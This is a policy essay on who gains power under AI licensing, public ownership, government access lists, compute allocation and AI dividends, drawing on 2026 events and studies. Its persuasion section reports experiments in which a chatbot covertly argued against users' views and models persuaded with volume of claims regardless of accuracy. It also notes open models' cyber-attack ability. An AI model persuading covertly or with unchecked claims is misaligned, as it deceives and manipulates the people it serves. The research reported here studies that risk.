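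The study can't show that state ownership caused these problems, because repressive governments are more likely to take over the media. Ownership is also a rough measure of control. It groups a broadcaster that has a protected board with one that takes instructions from a ministry, and it counts a private station as independent even if its owner is afraid to offend the officials who renew its licence.

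### Could an AI licence influence what models say?

American television licences now last eight years, but frontier developers release new models every few months. Under strict licensing they would need approval for each one, so officials would have about as many opportunities to apply pressure as the radio commission had with its three-month licences. A developer would also lose customers with each delay. A company in that position might well make its next model more agreeable to the government without being asked.

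If a licence depended only on whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, officials would have little excuse to examine the opinions in its output. A standard such as "public interest" would give them an excuse, and a test for manipulation or misinformation might too. China's rules already go much further, since its regulator judges models largely by their political content.

The US government has so far tried to influence models' answers mainly as a customer. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that developers should not build into them. The order's supporters could cite Google's image generator, which in 2024 produced racially diverse pictures of America's founders and other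 historical figures because the company had tuned it to show a range of people. A government can reasonably refuse to buy a tool that gets history wrong.

The order applies only to federal purchases, and it says the government should hesitate to regulate what private companies sell to others. But training a separate model for one customer is expensive, so a change made to satisfy federal buyers could affect all of a company's customers. Neutrality is also hard to define. Officials who object to one set of political assumptions may regard their own as plain fact, and a later administration could keep the order's wording and change the examples. A company that dislikes the terms can give up federal sales, but if the same terms were part of a licence, it would have to give up the American market.

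Developers would probably rely on the First Amendment to resist such terms. Lawyers disagree about whether it protects what a model produces. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that it generally does, largely because people have a right to receive information as well as to speak. Peter Salib argues that it doesn't, because no person chose or intended the particular words. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that courts would probably protect text that people use a model to create, but wouldn't treat the model itself as a speaker. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that a chatbot's output was speech.

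Mark and Scher think a model's weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than training algorithms do. Weights are billions of numbers that instruct a machine, and nobody reads or discusses them one by one. People do write, read and debate training algorithms, so they are more like the encryption program in Daniel Bernstein's case. But a restriction on weights could still violate the First Amendment if it stopped people from speaking. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink, though neither is speech.

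*Red Lion* would be of little help to the government in such a case, because models don't compete for a fixed number of frequencies. The government could point out that a handful of companies supply most of the leading models, but a similar argument failed in defence of Florida's newspaper law. Mark and Scher nevertheless expect that courts would allow licensing if it came with procedural safeguards. A 1965 film censorship case provides a model, requiring the censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly to defend a refusal and bear the burden of proof. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 had none of the film case's safeguards.

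The law is clearer about informal threats. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not use their regulatory powers to coerce companies into punishing speech that the officials dislike. But to benefit from the ruling, a company has to sue and prove what happened. When ABC suspended Kimmel, millions of people knew the same evening. During routine training, a developer could change how its model describes a president or a war, and users might never find out that the answers had changed, let alone that an official had asked for it.

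## Which groups would gain or lose influence over the controlled systems?

A group's influence depends on which decision it needs to change and who makes it. Under a statutory licence with published criteria, Congress writes a test for frontier models, an agency applies it and courts can review the result. Under a discretionary licence, the president's officials decide case by case and don't have to publish their reasons. Under public ownership, a board or department decides what to build, and Congress usually decides how much to spend. Money, information, votes and the power to withhold what others need therefore matter more in some arrangements than in others. The United States has tried only discretionary licensing for frontier AI, so the comparison of groups below is mostly inferred from the theories and the history of other industries.

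### What each group could offer or withhold

Leading developers would have influence in all three arrangements, because officials need their knowledge. A statutory licence could also protect them from competition. If the required tests cost $50 million a year, they would take up 0.5% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion and 50% for one with $100 million. But published criteria limit what a company can gain from friendly officials, since a rival that meets the same criteria can go to court.

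Under a discretionary licence, officials can do a developer a valuable favour by deciding quickly. A company that expects $50 million a day from a new model forgoes $1.5 billion during a 30-day review, so it has reason to stay on close terms with the people who could shorten the review and to keep its criticism private. Under public ownership, shareholders would lose most of their influence, but managers and researchers might keep theirs. The officials who took over the American telephone network in 1918 depended on AT&T's managers. AI researchers could threaten to leave for a private competitor if one still existed.

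Smaller developers have less money for lobbying, but legislators can exempt them, as the FRONTIER Act partly does. Any licence would be harder for open-weight developers to meet, because they can't withdraw a model after release. If the criteria require a working off switch, they would fail even with good test results. If licensing were left to officials' discretion, small companies would struggle to get officials' attention, although officials might also leave them alone. Under public ownership, their position would depend on whether the state published its models.

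Chip makers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers provide things that a government couldn't soon replace. They would normally side with developers, since each approved model brings them business. But chip makers need export licences, which are at the discretion of the Commerce Department. The department also stopped Anthropic's models, so chip makers might hesitate to defend a developer in a dispute with it. Under public ownership, suppliers would become government contractors. They could spread data centres over many congressional districts, as Lockheed Martin did with work on its fighter, and then press Congress to keep paying for them.

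Businesses that use AI want low prices and dependable access, but most have too little at stake to lobby alone. Published criteria for access would let them plan. If officials choose the customers, approved businesses won't want to risk their advantage by complaining, and the others may never learn why officials left them out. Customers of a state-owned developer would probably demand prices below cost, leaving taxpayers to cover the loss.

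Unions would gain most from public ownership. A private company that raises pay has to find the money from customers or investors, whereas a state laboratory can ask Congress, whose members need votes. But Britain's miners had influence because they could cut off the electricity supply, and data centres need few workers once built. Researchers and engineers could do more damage by stopping work, but few of them belong to unions. Under licensing, a union's influence would depend on the criteria for granting a licence. It could say little about a test for catastrophic risk, but a test that included job losses would give it a part in every decision.

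The influence of safety and civil-liberties groups depends heavily on information. Under a statutory licence, they could study the criteria, comment on proposed changes and sue, as opponents of nuclear power did once the law required public hearings. If officials had discretion over licensing, the groups may first have to sue to see the rules, as Protect Democracy has done. Public ownership could give them a hearing in Congress, or shut them out if the government classified the work. The groups also disagree, because safety campaigners want someone to have the power to stop a release, while civil-liberties groups worry about who would hold that power.

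Security agencies gain influence from secrecy because outsiders can't check their evidence about foreign spies and armies. They benefit most when the rules leave decisions to officials' discretion, and the director of the National Security Agency already decides which models the executive order covers. A statute could require the agencies to show their evidence to a judge. If the state owned the models, the agencies would be important customers but would have to compete with other departments for computing power.

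Voters have the most influence over a statutory licence while Congress is writing the law, because few people would follow an agency's later decisions about testing. Under a secret discretionary licence, they can judge only the president's general record. Public ownership would give voters simpler things to judge, such as prices, jobs and any dividend, and would also give politicians more favours to hand out before an election.

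| Group | Statutory licence | Discretionary licence | Public ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Strong: expertise and lawsuits | Strong with access, weak without it | Strong for key staff, weak for shareholders |
| Smaller and open-weight developers | Moderate: exemptions | Weak | Depends on whether the state shares its models |
| Chip and energy suppliers | Moderate: investment | Moderate, but they need other permits | Strong: contracts and local jobs |
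| Business users | Moderate: predictable rules | Strong for a few approved customers | Moderate: pressure for low prices |
| Unions | Weak unless criteria cover jobs | Weak unless the president needs them | Moderate to strong: votes and strikes |
| Safety and civil-liberties groups | Moderate to strong: hearings and lawsuits | Weak: publicity and document requests | Weak if the work is secret |
| Security agencies | Moderate: technical advice | Strong: secret evidence | Strong, with rivals inside government |
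| Voters | Moderate at first, weak later | Weak | Moderate: visible costs and benefits |

### Would other industries use a regulator to block AI?

Many groups with no role in building AI could lose business to it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects them to lobby any central regulator. He lists schools and universities, healthcare, finance, lawyers and the media, which include some of the most powerful lobbies in American politics. A single agency with authority over general-purpose models would create what he calls a "legal chokepoint", where each group could seek rules that slow AI down or make it less useful. One such rule might require a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with the profession's work, and Ball cites a Nevada bill along these lines. He accepts that these groups may defend their interests,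 but he thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly instead of passing them to a supposedly technical agency.

Ball would let several private bodies certify developers under government supervision. Developers would join voluntarily, and in return the law would protect them from liability when customers misused their models. He argues that competition between the certifiers would reduce the danger of giving one regulator a monopoly.

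Private control is also open to capture. Developers that can choose a certifier have reason to avoid a strict one, much as banks before the 2008 financial crisis could take a mortgage security to whichever rating agency would grade it highest. Ball promises safeguards against a race to the bottom, but the officials who enforced them would attract the same lobbying. Without outside control, executives, investors and large customers would make the decisions. Ball says that frontier developers could gain great political power, and accepts that regulatory capture can happen without corruption.

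The Nevada bill weakens part of Ball's case because it went to a legislature, which shows that professions can seek protection without a central regulator. Ball agrees that they will try under any system. How much a regulator adds to the danger that they succeed depends on its powers. A hospital association could do little to win protection under a test of whether a model might kill more than 50 people, but it could do a lot under a test of whether a release served the public interest.

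Parliamentary debates give Ball's prediction some support. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and used a language model to pick out the 5,317 that linked AI to work. A human coder agreed with the model on relevance in 97.8% of 538 speeches. Investment and support for adoption made up 55.2% of the responses that speakers mentioned, regulation or restriction 21.8%, training 20.6% and compensation for workers 2.3%.

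Protection for copyright, the creative industries and the media was the largest topic in the discussion of regulation, at 36.1%. The smallest, at 13%, covered human oversight, safeguards for platform workers and limits on software that manages staff. This is roughly what Ball would expect, since publishers and film studios are better organised than warehouse workers. But the largest topic still made up only about 8% of all responses, so the creative industries and media had not dominated the debate.

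Chueri and Törnberg also found that governing parties were somewhat more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity and to favour investment, after allowing for ideology. If officials act in line with what their parties say, those in charge of licensing or a state laboratory will lean towards adoption, which would help developers more than the professions Ball worries about. However, the study measures speeches rather than laws, and it can't show who had lobbied the speakers.

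### How companies reacted to discretion

The events of June 2026 partly test the idea that government discretion favours companies with access to officials. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), a summary of reporting by Politico, describes companies that were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls. An adviser who works with leading laboratories said they seemed to be "walking on eggshells". The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, called for a formal process to replace one-off licences, and some people in the industry missed the Biden administration's approach to regulation. So at least some companies preferred predictable rules to a chance of special treatment.

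A few people did have better access than the rest. President Trump said that month that he would invite the "12 or 15" top AI executives to discuss giving the public a share of their companies. In July, OpenAI reportedly offered a 5% stake. *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (Techdirt, 2026), an opinion piece, argues that companies were buying protection from political attack. It contrasts AI investors' loud objections to President Biden's mild rules with their silence about Trump's plans, and notes that Trump had just given one of those investors, Marc Andreessen, a seat on a Pentagon policy board. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that the directors of Innovation Council Action, an advocacy group, include executives at David Sacks's venture capital firm. Sacks has advised Trump on AI.

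None of this shows that access changed a decision. The investors may have kept quiet because they agreed with Trump or expected to make money. Access also offered limited protection. The industry had bet heavily on Trump's initial hands-off approach, but his administration restricted models from two leading developers in a single month.

### Lobbying and campaign money

AI developers have spent more on lobbying as the government has taken more control. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, says OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, while Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in previous years, but both have many other interests in Washington.

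The June restrictions can't explain most of the increase. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two developers together spent $3.17 million in the second quarter, which implies they spent about $2.6 million in the first, before any restriction. Spending jumped again in the third quarter, when the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). These sums are tiny for companies of this size and exclude spending on elections.

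Most of the election money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts independently of candidates. One super PAC, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $27.9 million spent on the industry's side and $44.4 million spent by safety groups and by populist groups that want to make the industry's money a liability for candidates.

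The industry spent no more than its critics, contrary to what Olson's theory would predict, but much of the critics' money came from within the industry. Anthropic gave $40 million to a non-profit linked to Public First. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic forbade the use of its donations on elections, but its chief executive and some of its researchers also gave to Public First's super PACs. Teachers' unions and AI employees helped fund one of the populist groups. Anthropic's spending is compatible with seeking to gain from rules that its rivals would find harder to meet, and also with simply thinking the rules necessary. Either way, the leading developers didn't act as a single interest group.

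The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law who was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was also a defeat for supporters of light regulation.

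Leading the Future then spent mostly on safe seats, a cheap way for a group to look powerful without changing any results. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that was the model for AI super PACs, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White argues that such groups get much of their leverage from legislators' fear of them, so a bad election weakens them even where they spent nothing.

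Party explains the November election results better than AI money does. Leading the Future did badly. Its largest spending in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost. All ten candidates the populist groups opposed in the general election lost, but nine of them were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. Public First offers a better test because it backed candidates from both parties. Gage reports that its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost.

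The money may still affect what Congress does next. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects legislators to fear the industry's super PACs less and to pass a law in early 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. If that happens, the industry's critics will have won a statutory licensing requirement although most of the industry's campaign money went to the other side.

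### What voters decided

Polls differ on how much AI mattered to voters. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, who found that AI drove the vote of only 1%. Both figures could be right, because a voter can call several issues major but usually has one main reason for their choice. Buchanan's respondents also put AI companies and data centres among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on. Such broad but shallow support for a crackdown could help a bill through Congress, but few of these voters would keep track of a regulator's decisions afterwards.

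Voters had more direct power over data centres. On 3 November, opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that some Ohio towns banned all data centres, while others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. Data centres can bring jobs and tax revenue, but voters worried about electricity, water, noise and land. Campaigners probably chose places where they expected to win, so the local results may overstate national opposition. But *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (Newsweek, 2026) cites a Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

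Olson's theory helps explain why local opponents succeeded. A town is a much smaller group than a nation, and each resident has more to lose from a large industrial site nearby. Some opponents were also experienced. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, notes that Black environmental organisers had fought this battle for years.

Candidates also campaigned on the issue. In Texas, James Talarico won a Senate seat after calling for an end to the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) puts the exemption's projected cost at nearly $3.3 billion. Stigler doubted that politicians would often campaign against a costly favour to an industry. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis that found that Democrats ran advertisements against technology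 companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and governors' races.

The industry's structural power didn't prevent any of this. Technology shares fell after the election because investors feared slower construction, and Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. The threat of losing investment didn't persuade local voters, though officials who depend on it for economic growth may still soften the restrictions.

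Licensing AI models would leave towns free to refuse data centres. Public ownership could remove much of that freedom, because local planning rules generally don't bind the federal government on its own land. The government could build a data centre in a town that had voted against it, and residents would have to take their objections to Congress.

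## Who would get the AI, the computing power and the money?

A government that controlled frontier AI could decide who gets early access to the strongest models, who gets computing time and who shares in the companies' profits. In June 2026, American officials began to influence who got early access, and several governments already hand out computing time. The profits are still hypothetical, because OpenAI and Anthropic weren't making any when politicians began to argue over how to share them.

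### What a better model does for a lobby

Suppose a regulator publishes a 300-page proposal and allows 60 days for comments. Within a week, a trade association with a strong AI model could compare the proposal with existing law, estimate the cost to each member, draft replacement clauses and look for grounds to sue. In Hall and Deardorff's theory, lobbyists gain influence by doing work that friendly officials have no time for. With the model, the association could offer officials more of this work than before, while its opponents were still reading the proposal.

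Most of this advantage disappears if the opponents have an equally good model. A small campaign group might gain more than the association, since it could never afford the lawyers. In September 2026 Mozilla put the best open-weight model three points behind the leading closed model on a standard index, at 60% of the price. Routine drafting doesn't need the newest model. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had written it for a councillor. Exclusive access should matter more for difficult work, such as finding an overlooked conflict between two statutes.

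Researchers have measured AI's power to persuade more carefully than its other uses in lobbying. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reported a series of contests between AI and human experts. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In another test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and canvassers raised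 it by 7 pence.

AI seems to have beaten the debaters by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false. A lobby that cared only about winning would therefore have little reason to make its AI accurate. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later.

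Unlike most voters, these participants had agreed to have the conversation. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into two steps, in which a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested both steps on 3,160 registered voters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. The voters first spent four weeks getting used to a custom-built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

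The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical yes-or-no vote, those would be shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, though the 1-point shift was too small to distinguish from zero. The covert chatbot had few chances to make its argument. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen any mention of basic income, so Velez and colleagues added economic news and topic suggestions to the home page. By the end, 40% of users still hadn't seen basic income mentioned.

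A group with privileged access to a persuasive model would therefore find it hard to sway the general public in secret. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes further and argues that nobody has evidence of strong AI persuasion outside experiments, although every campaign can use the technology. This lack of evidence isn't very reassuring, because a shift of one or two points would be hard to detect in an election result. Campaigns were also still experimenting with AI text messages to voters in October 2026, according to *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News).

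Officials may be easier to reach than voters, since reading submissions and meeting lobbyists is part of their job, but they also know more about the subject and hear from the other side. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

Equal access wouldn't remove every advantage, because whoever controls a model can decide which positions it will argue for. Today the developer decides. Models already differ in persuasiveness. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements and that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. Under state control, officials could require a model to help people argue one side of a question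 and refuse to help the other side.

### Who was on the lists in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, developers decided who got early access to their most powerful models. Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme, Daybreak. In mid-July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration had begun to make that decision itself (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)).

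The known recipients were mostly large companies and security specialists. After the Commerce Department's order of 12 June, the industrial-security company Dragos and the network-equipment maker Cisco kept access to a preview version of Mythos, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost access, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Two weeks later the government cleared more than 100 companies and institutions to use Mythos 5. Many were Fortune 500 companies, according to an unnamed source in *Anthropic cleared to release Mythos AI to 100 US firms* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went first to 20 partners. In a memo quoted by Quartz (2026), Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

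OpenAI couldn't explain how officials chose. Its executives said the company sent the government a list and got feedback on it, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. The White House denies having chosen anyone. "No such permission is required or granted", an official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that the timing and scope of a release were up to the company. That denial is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo, unless the government offered only advice and OpenAI didn't dare ignore it.

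By September, companies were competing to become "trusted partners" under the executive order. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Developers of open models had less chance to prepare for the new system. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration had largely left them out when it previewed its secret release framework to the industry.

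The Center for American Progress argues that, without public rules, an administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has reported anything like this. If it happened, the excluded party would have little basis for a challenge.

### How long a head start lasts

In that example, the Democrats could still use every model already on sale. The Republicans' advantage would be the difference between the new model and the previous one, and would last only until the new model's general release. For GPT-5.6 that wait was 12 days, which is too short to transform a campaign, but a president who controlled the release date could make the wait much longer.

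If the government also kept the leading American models off the market, everyone else would have to use open-weight models, and the advantage would depend on how far behind those were. Raschka measures an open model's lag from the first day a public closed model reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days, about three months. It grows by a day each day until a better open model is released, then drops suddenly. Epoch AI, which uses a different index, puts the average gap since January at four months.

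The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Kimi K3.1 Pro may have narrowed the gap since then. Britain's AI Security Institute found that it performed about as well as Mythos 5 at attacking three new simulated networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The US government had let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 in June, and by November anyone with enough chips could run a model roughly as good at these attacks.

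Those months are the best argument for a short list, because an approved bank can use the model to find and repair its own flaws before criminals have anything as good. A small hospital that isn't on the list doesn't get that time, and may face the same attacks with fewer staff. Even a model that trails the best ones can already do a lot of damage. In a controlled test, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could break into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

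Each head start is temporary, but a group with a permanent place on the list would get a new one with every release. The head start could also be longer than the published gaps suggest, because those gaps are measured only between models that the public can use. If a government shared a laboratory's private model with a favoured group four months before release, and open models took three months after release to catch up, the group would be seven months ahead of anyone who relied on open models.

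### Who gets the chips

Running a large AI model costs money even if downloading it is free. Raschka lists Amazon's open-weight Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of 14 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that even Moonshot AI ran short of computing power and stopped taking new subscribers three days after it launched Kimi K3 in July. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. If the US government decided who could use American data centres, it would therefore also have a say over many users of free models.

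Suppose a government has 10,000 advanced chips to allocate for a month. If such chips rent for $3 an hour each, a month's use is worth about $22 million, so giving it away is a large subsidy. The simplest method is to auction the time, which is quick and gives bidders no reason to flatter officials. But an auction favours bidders who can make the most money from the computing time. A drug company that expects to earn $100 million from its research will outbid a university that plans to publish its discovery freely.

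India has tried to reduce this problem with subsidies. Under its national AI programme, private companies supply the chips and the government pays up to 40% of an approved user's costs. Users pay the rest, so they still have a reason not to waste computing time. But officials have to approve the users, and they individually choose who gets the larger awards. In 2025 they gave a start-up called Sarvam AI six months' use of 4,096 Nvidia chips to build an Indian language model.

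Choosing by official priority makes most sense in an emergency. In March 2020 the White House, the Department of Energy and IBM brought together supercomputer owners to support Covid-19 research, and expert panels reviewed proposals within days. The goal was clear and almost nobody disputed it. "National competitiveness" is a much vaguer goal, and most industries could claim to serve it. Groups with political connections or jobs to offer would have the best chance of getting their work called a priority.

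Peer review takes more of the decision away from politicians. The Department of Energy gives scientists 60% of the time on its leading supercomputers at two laboratories through a competition called INCITE, in which outside experts judge the proposals. The department keeps part of the rest for projects that suit its own aims. INCITE applicants normally submit proposals in June and start work in January, by which time open-weight models may have caught up with the closed models that were leading when they applied.

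Expert judgement is also less reliable than it looks. In a 2018 experiment, 43 reviewers assessed 25 medical grant applications, and reviewers of the same application agreed no more than they would have by chance. All the applications were fairly strong, so experts may still be good at rejecting bad ones. When they can't rank the good ones, they may rely on reputation, which helps famous laboratories.

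A lottery removes that advantage, since lobbying can't influence a random draw. The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has used one since 2022 to choose among small-grant applications that reviewers consider good enough. But lotteries can attract speculators. In the 1980s the US government gave out mobile-phone licences by lottery, and one group of winners sold the licence for Cape Cod to a telephone company for about $41 million. A ban on reselling computing time would prevent this, but applicants would still lobby over who could enter the draw.

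Public programmes are still small compared with the industry. When the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of a national AI research resource in January 2024, Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits and Nvidia pledged $30 million in chips, software and support. Epoch AI expects the largest cloud companies to invest $770 billion in 2026, more than 15,000 times the two pledges combined. A programme that depends on donated computing also gives its donors some structural power, because they can stop donating.

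The Swiss public consortium that Mozilla describes avoided part of the problem by giving its model away. Groups that would never have won training time could use the model, although they still needed chips to run it.

### The arithmetic of a public dividend

According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, a 5% annual dividend from its proposed $7 trillion fund would pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,023 each for about 342 million people.

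It is less clear where the cash would come from. Munis (2026) points out in *'Make AI work for ordinary people'* that a company's shares can be worth a great deal while it makes no profit. Sanders replied that the public couldn't lose money because it would get its half of the stock without paying. But people who counted on a yearly payment would still lose that income if it stopped.

The $7 trillion is also only the public's half of the companies, so if dividends covered the payments, the companies would have to pay private shareholders the same amount, for a total of $700 billion a year. If they paid out only 1% of their value each year, the fund would receive $70 billion, or $205 a person. To make up the other $280 billion, it could sell 4% of its shares each year, but after ten years the public would own about 33% of the companies instead of 50%. The fund might still grow if share prices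 rose quickly, but the public's voting power would shrink.

Other politicians and executives have their own plans. Munis reports that Altman told Sanders he supported public equity but not a 50% stake. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly favours a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put equity into "Trump Accounts", the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. The White House hasn't said how large a stake it wants. The table assumes that each fund pays out 5% of its value a year. For Altman's and Bessent's plans, it also assumes a 5% stake in OpenAI and Anthropic alone, at Parekh's valuations.

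| Plan | Public stake | Who would benefit | Annual payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | 50% of large AI businesses | Everyone in the country | $1,023 each |
| Altman | 5% of leading developers | The public, through a shared fund | $18 each, if paid equally in cash |
| Lutnick | Not stated | Depends on the fund's rules | Impossible to calculate |
| Bessent | Not stated | Children with accounts | $1,700 per newborn, if only newborns qualified |

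The payments under Altman's and Bessent's approaches would come from the same $6.1 billion. That is about $18 each if shared among all Americans, or about $1,700 each if shared among the 3.6 million babies born in the United States each year, though the children couldn't normally withdraw the money until they turned 18. Under Lutnick's approach, the fund's managers might spend the money on roads, factories or more AI, and the industries that build those things would have a reason to lobby them.

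### How a payout creates its own defenders

Alaska's experience suggests that voters will defend a payment they can see. In 1976 Alaskans voted to save part of the state's oil revenue in a permanent fund, and since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident an annual dividend. When politicians asked voters in 1999 whether they could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, 83% said no. In the licence example, households hardly noticed a cost of $100 a year because it was spread across their bills. Alaskans, by contrast, can see how much their dividend has fallen, and they all find out at about the same time.

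But the dividend's defenders don't always win. In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker halved it to $1,022, and the state's supreme court later ruled that he had the power to do so. Mike Dunleavy was elected governor in 2018 after promising to restore the full payment. The next year, while pressing for a larger dividend, he vetoed about $130 million for the state university, whose supporters then organised as well. Legislators have since set the dividend year by year, and in 2025 it was $1,000.

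Norway saves its oil revenue and pays no dividend, so individual Norwegians have no payment of their own to defend. Each year the government may transfer roughly the fund's expected return, currently estimated at 3%, to the national budget. Groups that want the money have to compete for it in parliament with everyone else seeking public spending. The system relies on the main parties continuing to support the limit. In the United States, Munis notes, Texas and New Mexico have used their state funds mainly for education, which gives schools and universities a reason to defend the funds.

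An AI dividend could also turn its recipients into defenders of the AI companies. If a safety rule lowered the companies' value by 10%, Sanders's $1,023 dividend would fall by $102, and developers could tell every voter so. His bill would let the public's representatives put workers' welfare ahead of profits, but that would become harder as people relied more on the dividend. Governments could still share the profits while reducing this conflict. For instance, funding the payment with a tax on all large companies would make it depend much less on the success of AI.

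Norway limits the conflict by investing its fund only abroad, but ownership has still affected its policy. In November 2025 parliament suspended the rules under which the fund sells shares for ethical reasons, while the government reviewed them. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, feared that the rules could force the fund to sell its holdings in the largest technology companies. An American AI fund would be more exposed to this pressure, because it would own companies that the American government regulates.

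### Could AI divide the money better?

Officials could use AI to read every application for funding, check the costs and predict the results. This can help a great deal when everyone agrees on the goal. In 2018 Kirk Bansak and colleagues tested an algorithm that assigned refugees to places where people like them had found work. They estimated from past data that it would have raised refugees' employment by roughly 40–70% in the United States and Switzerland. The algorithm needed no extra money, and officials could check whether people found jobs.

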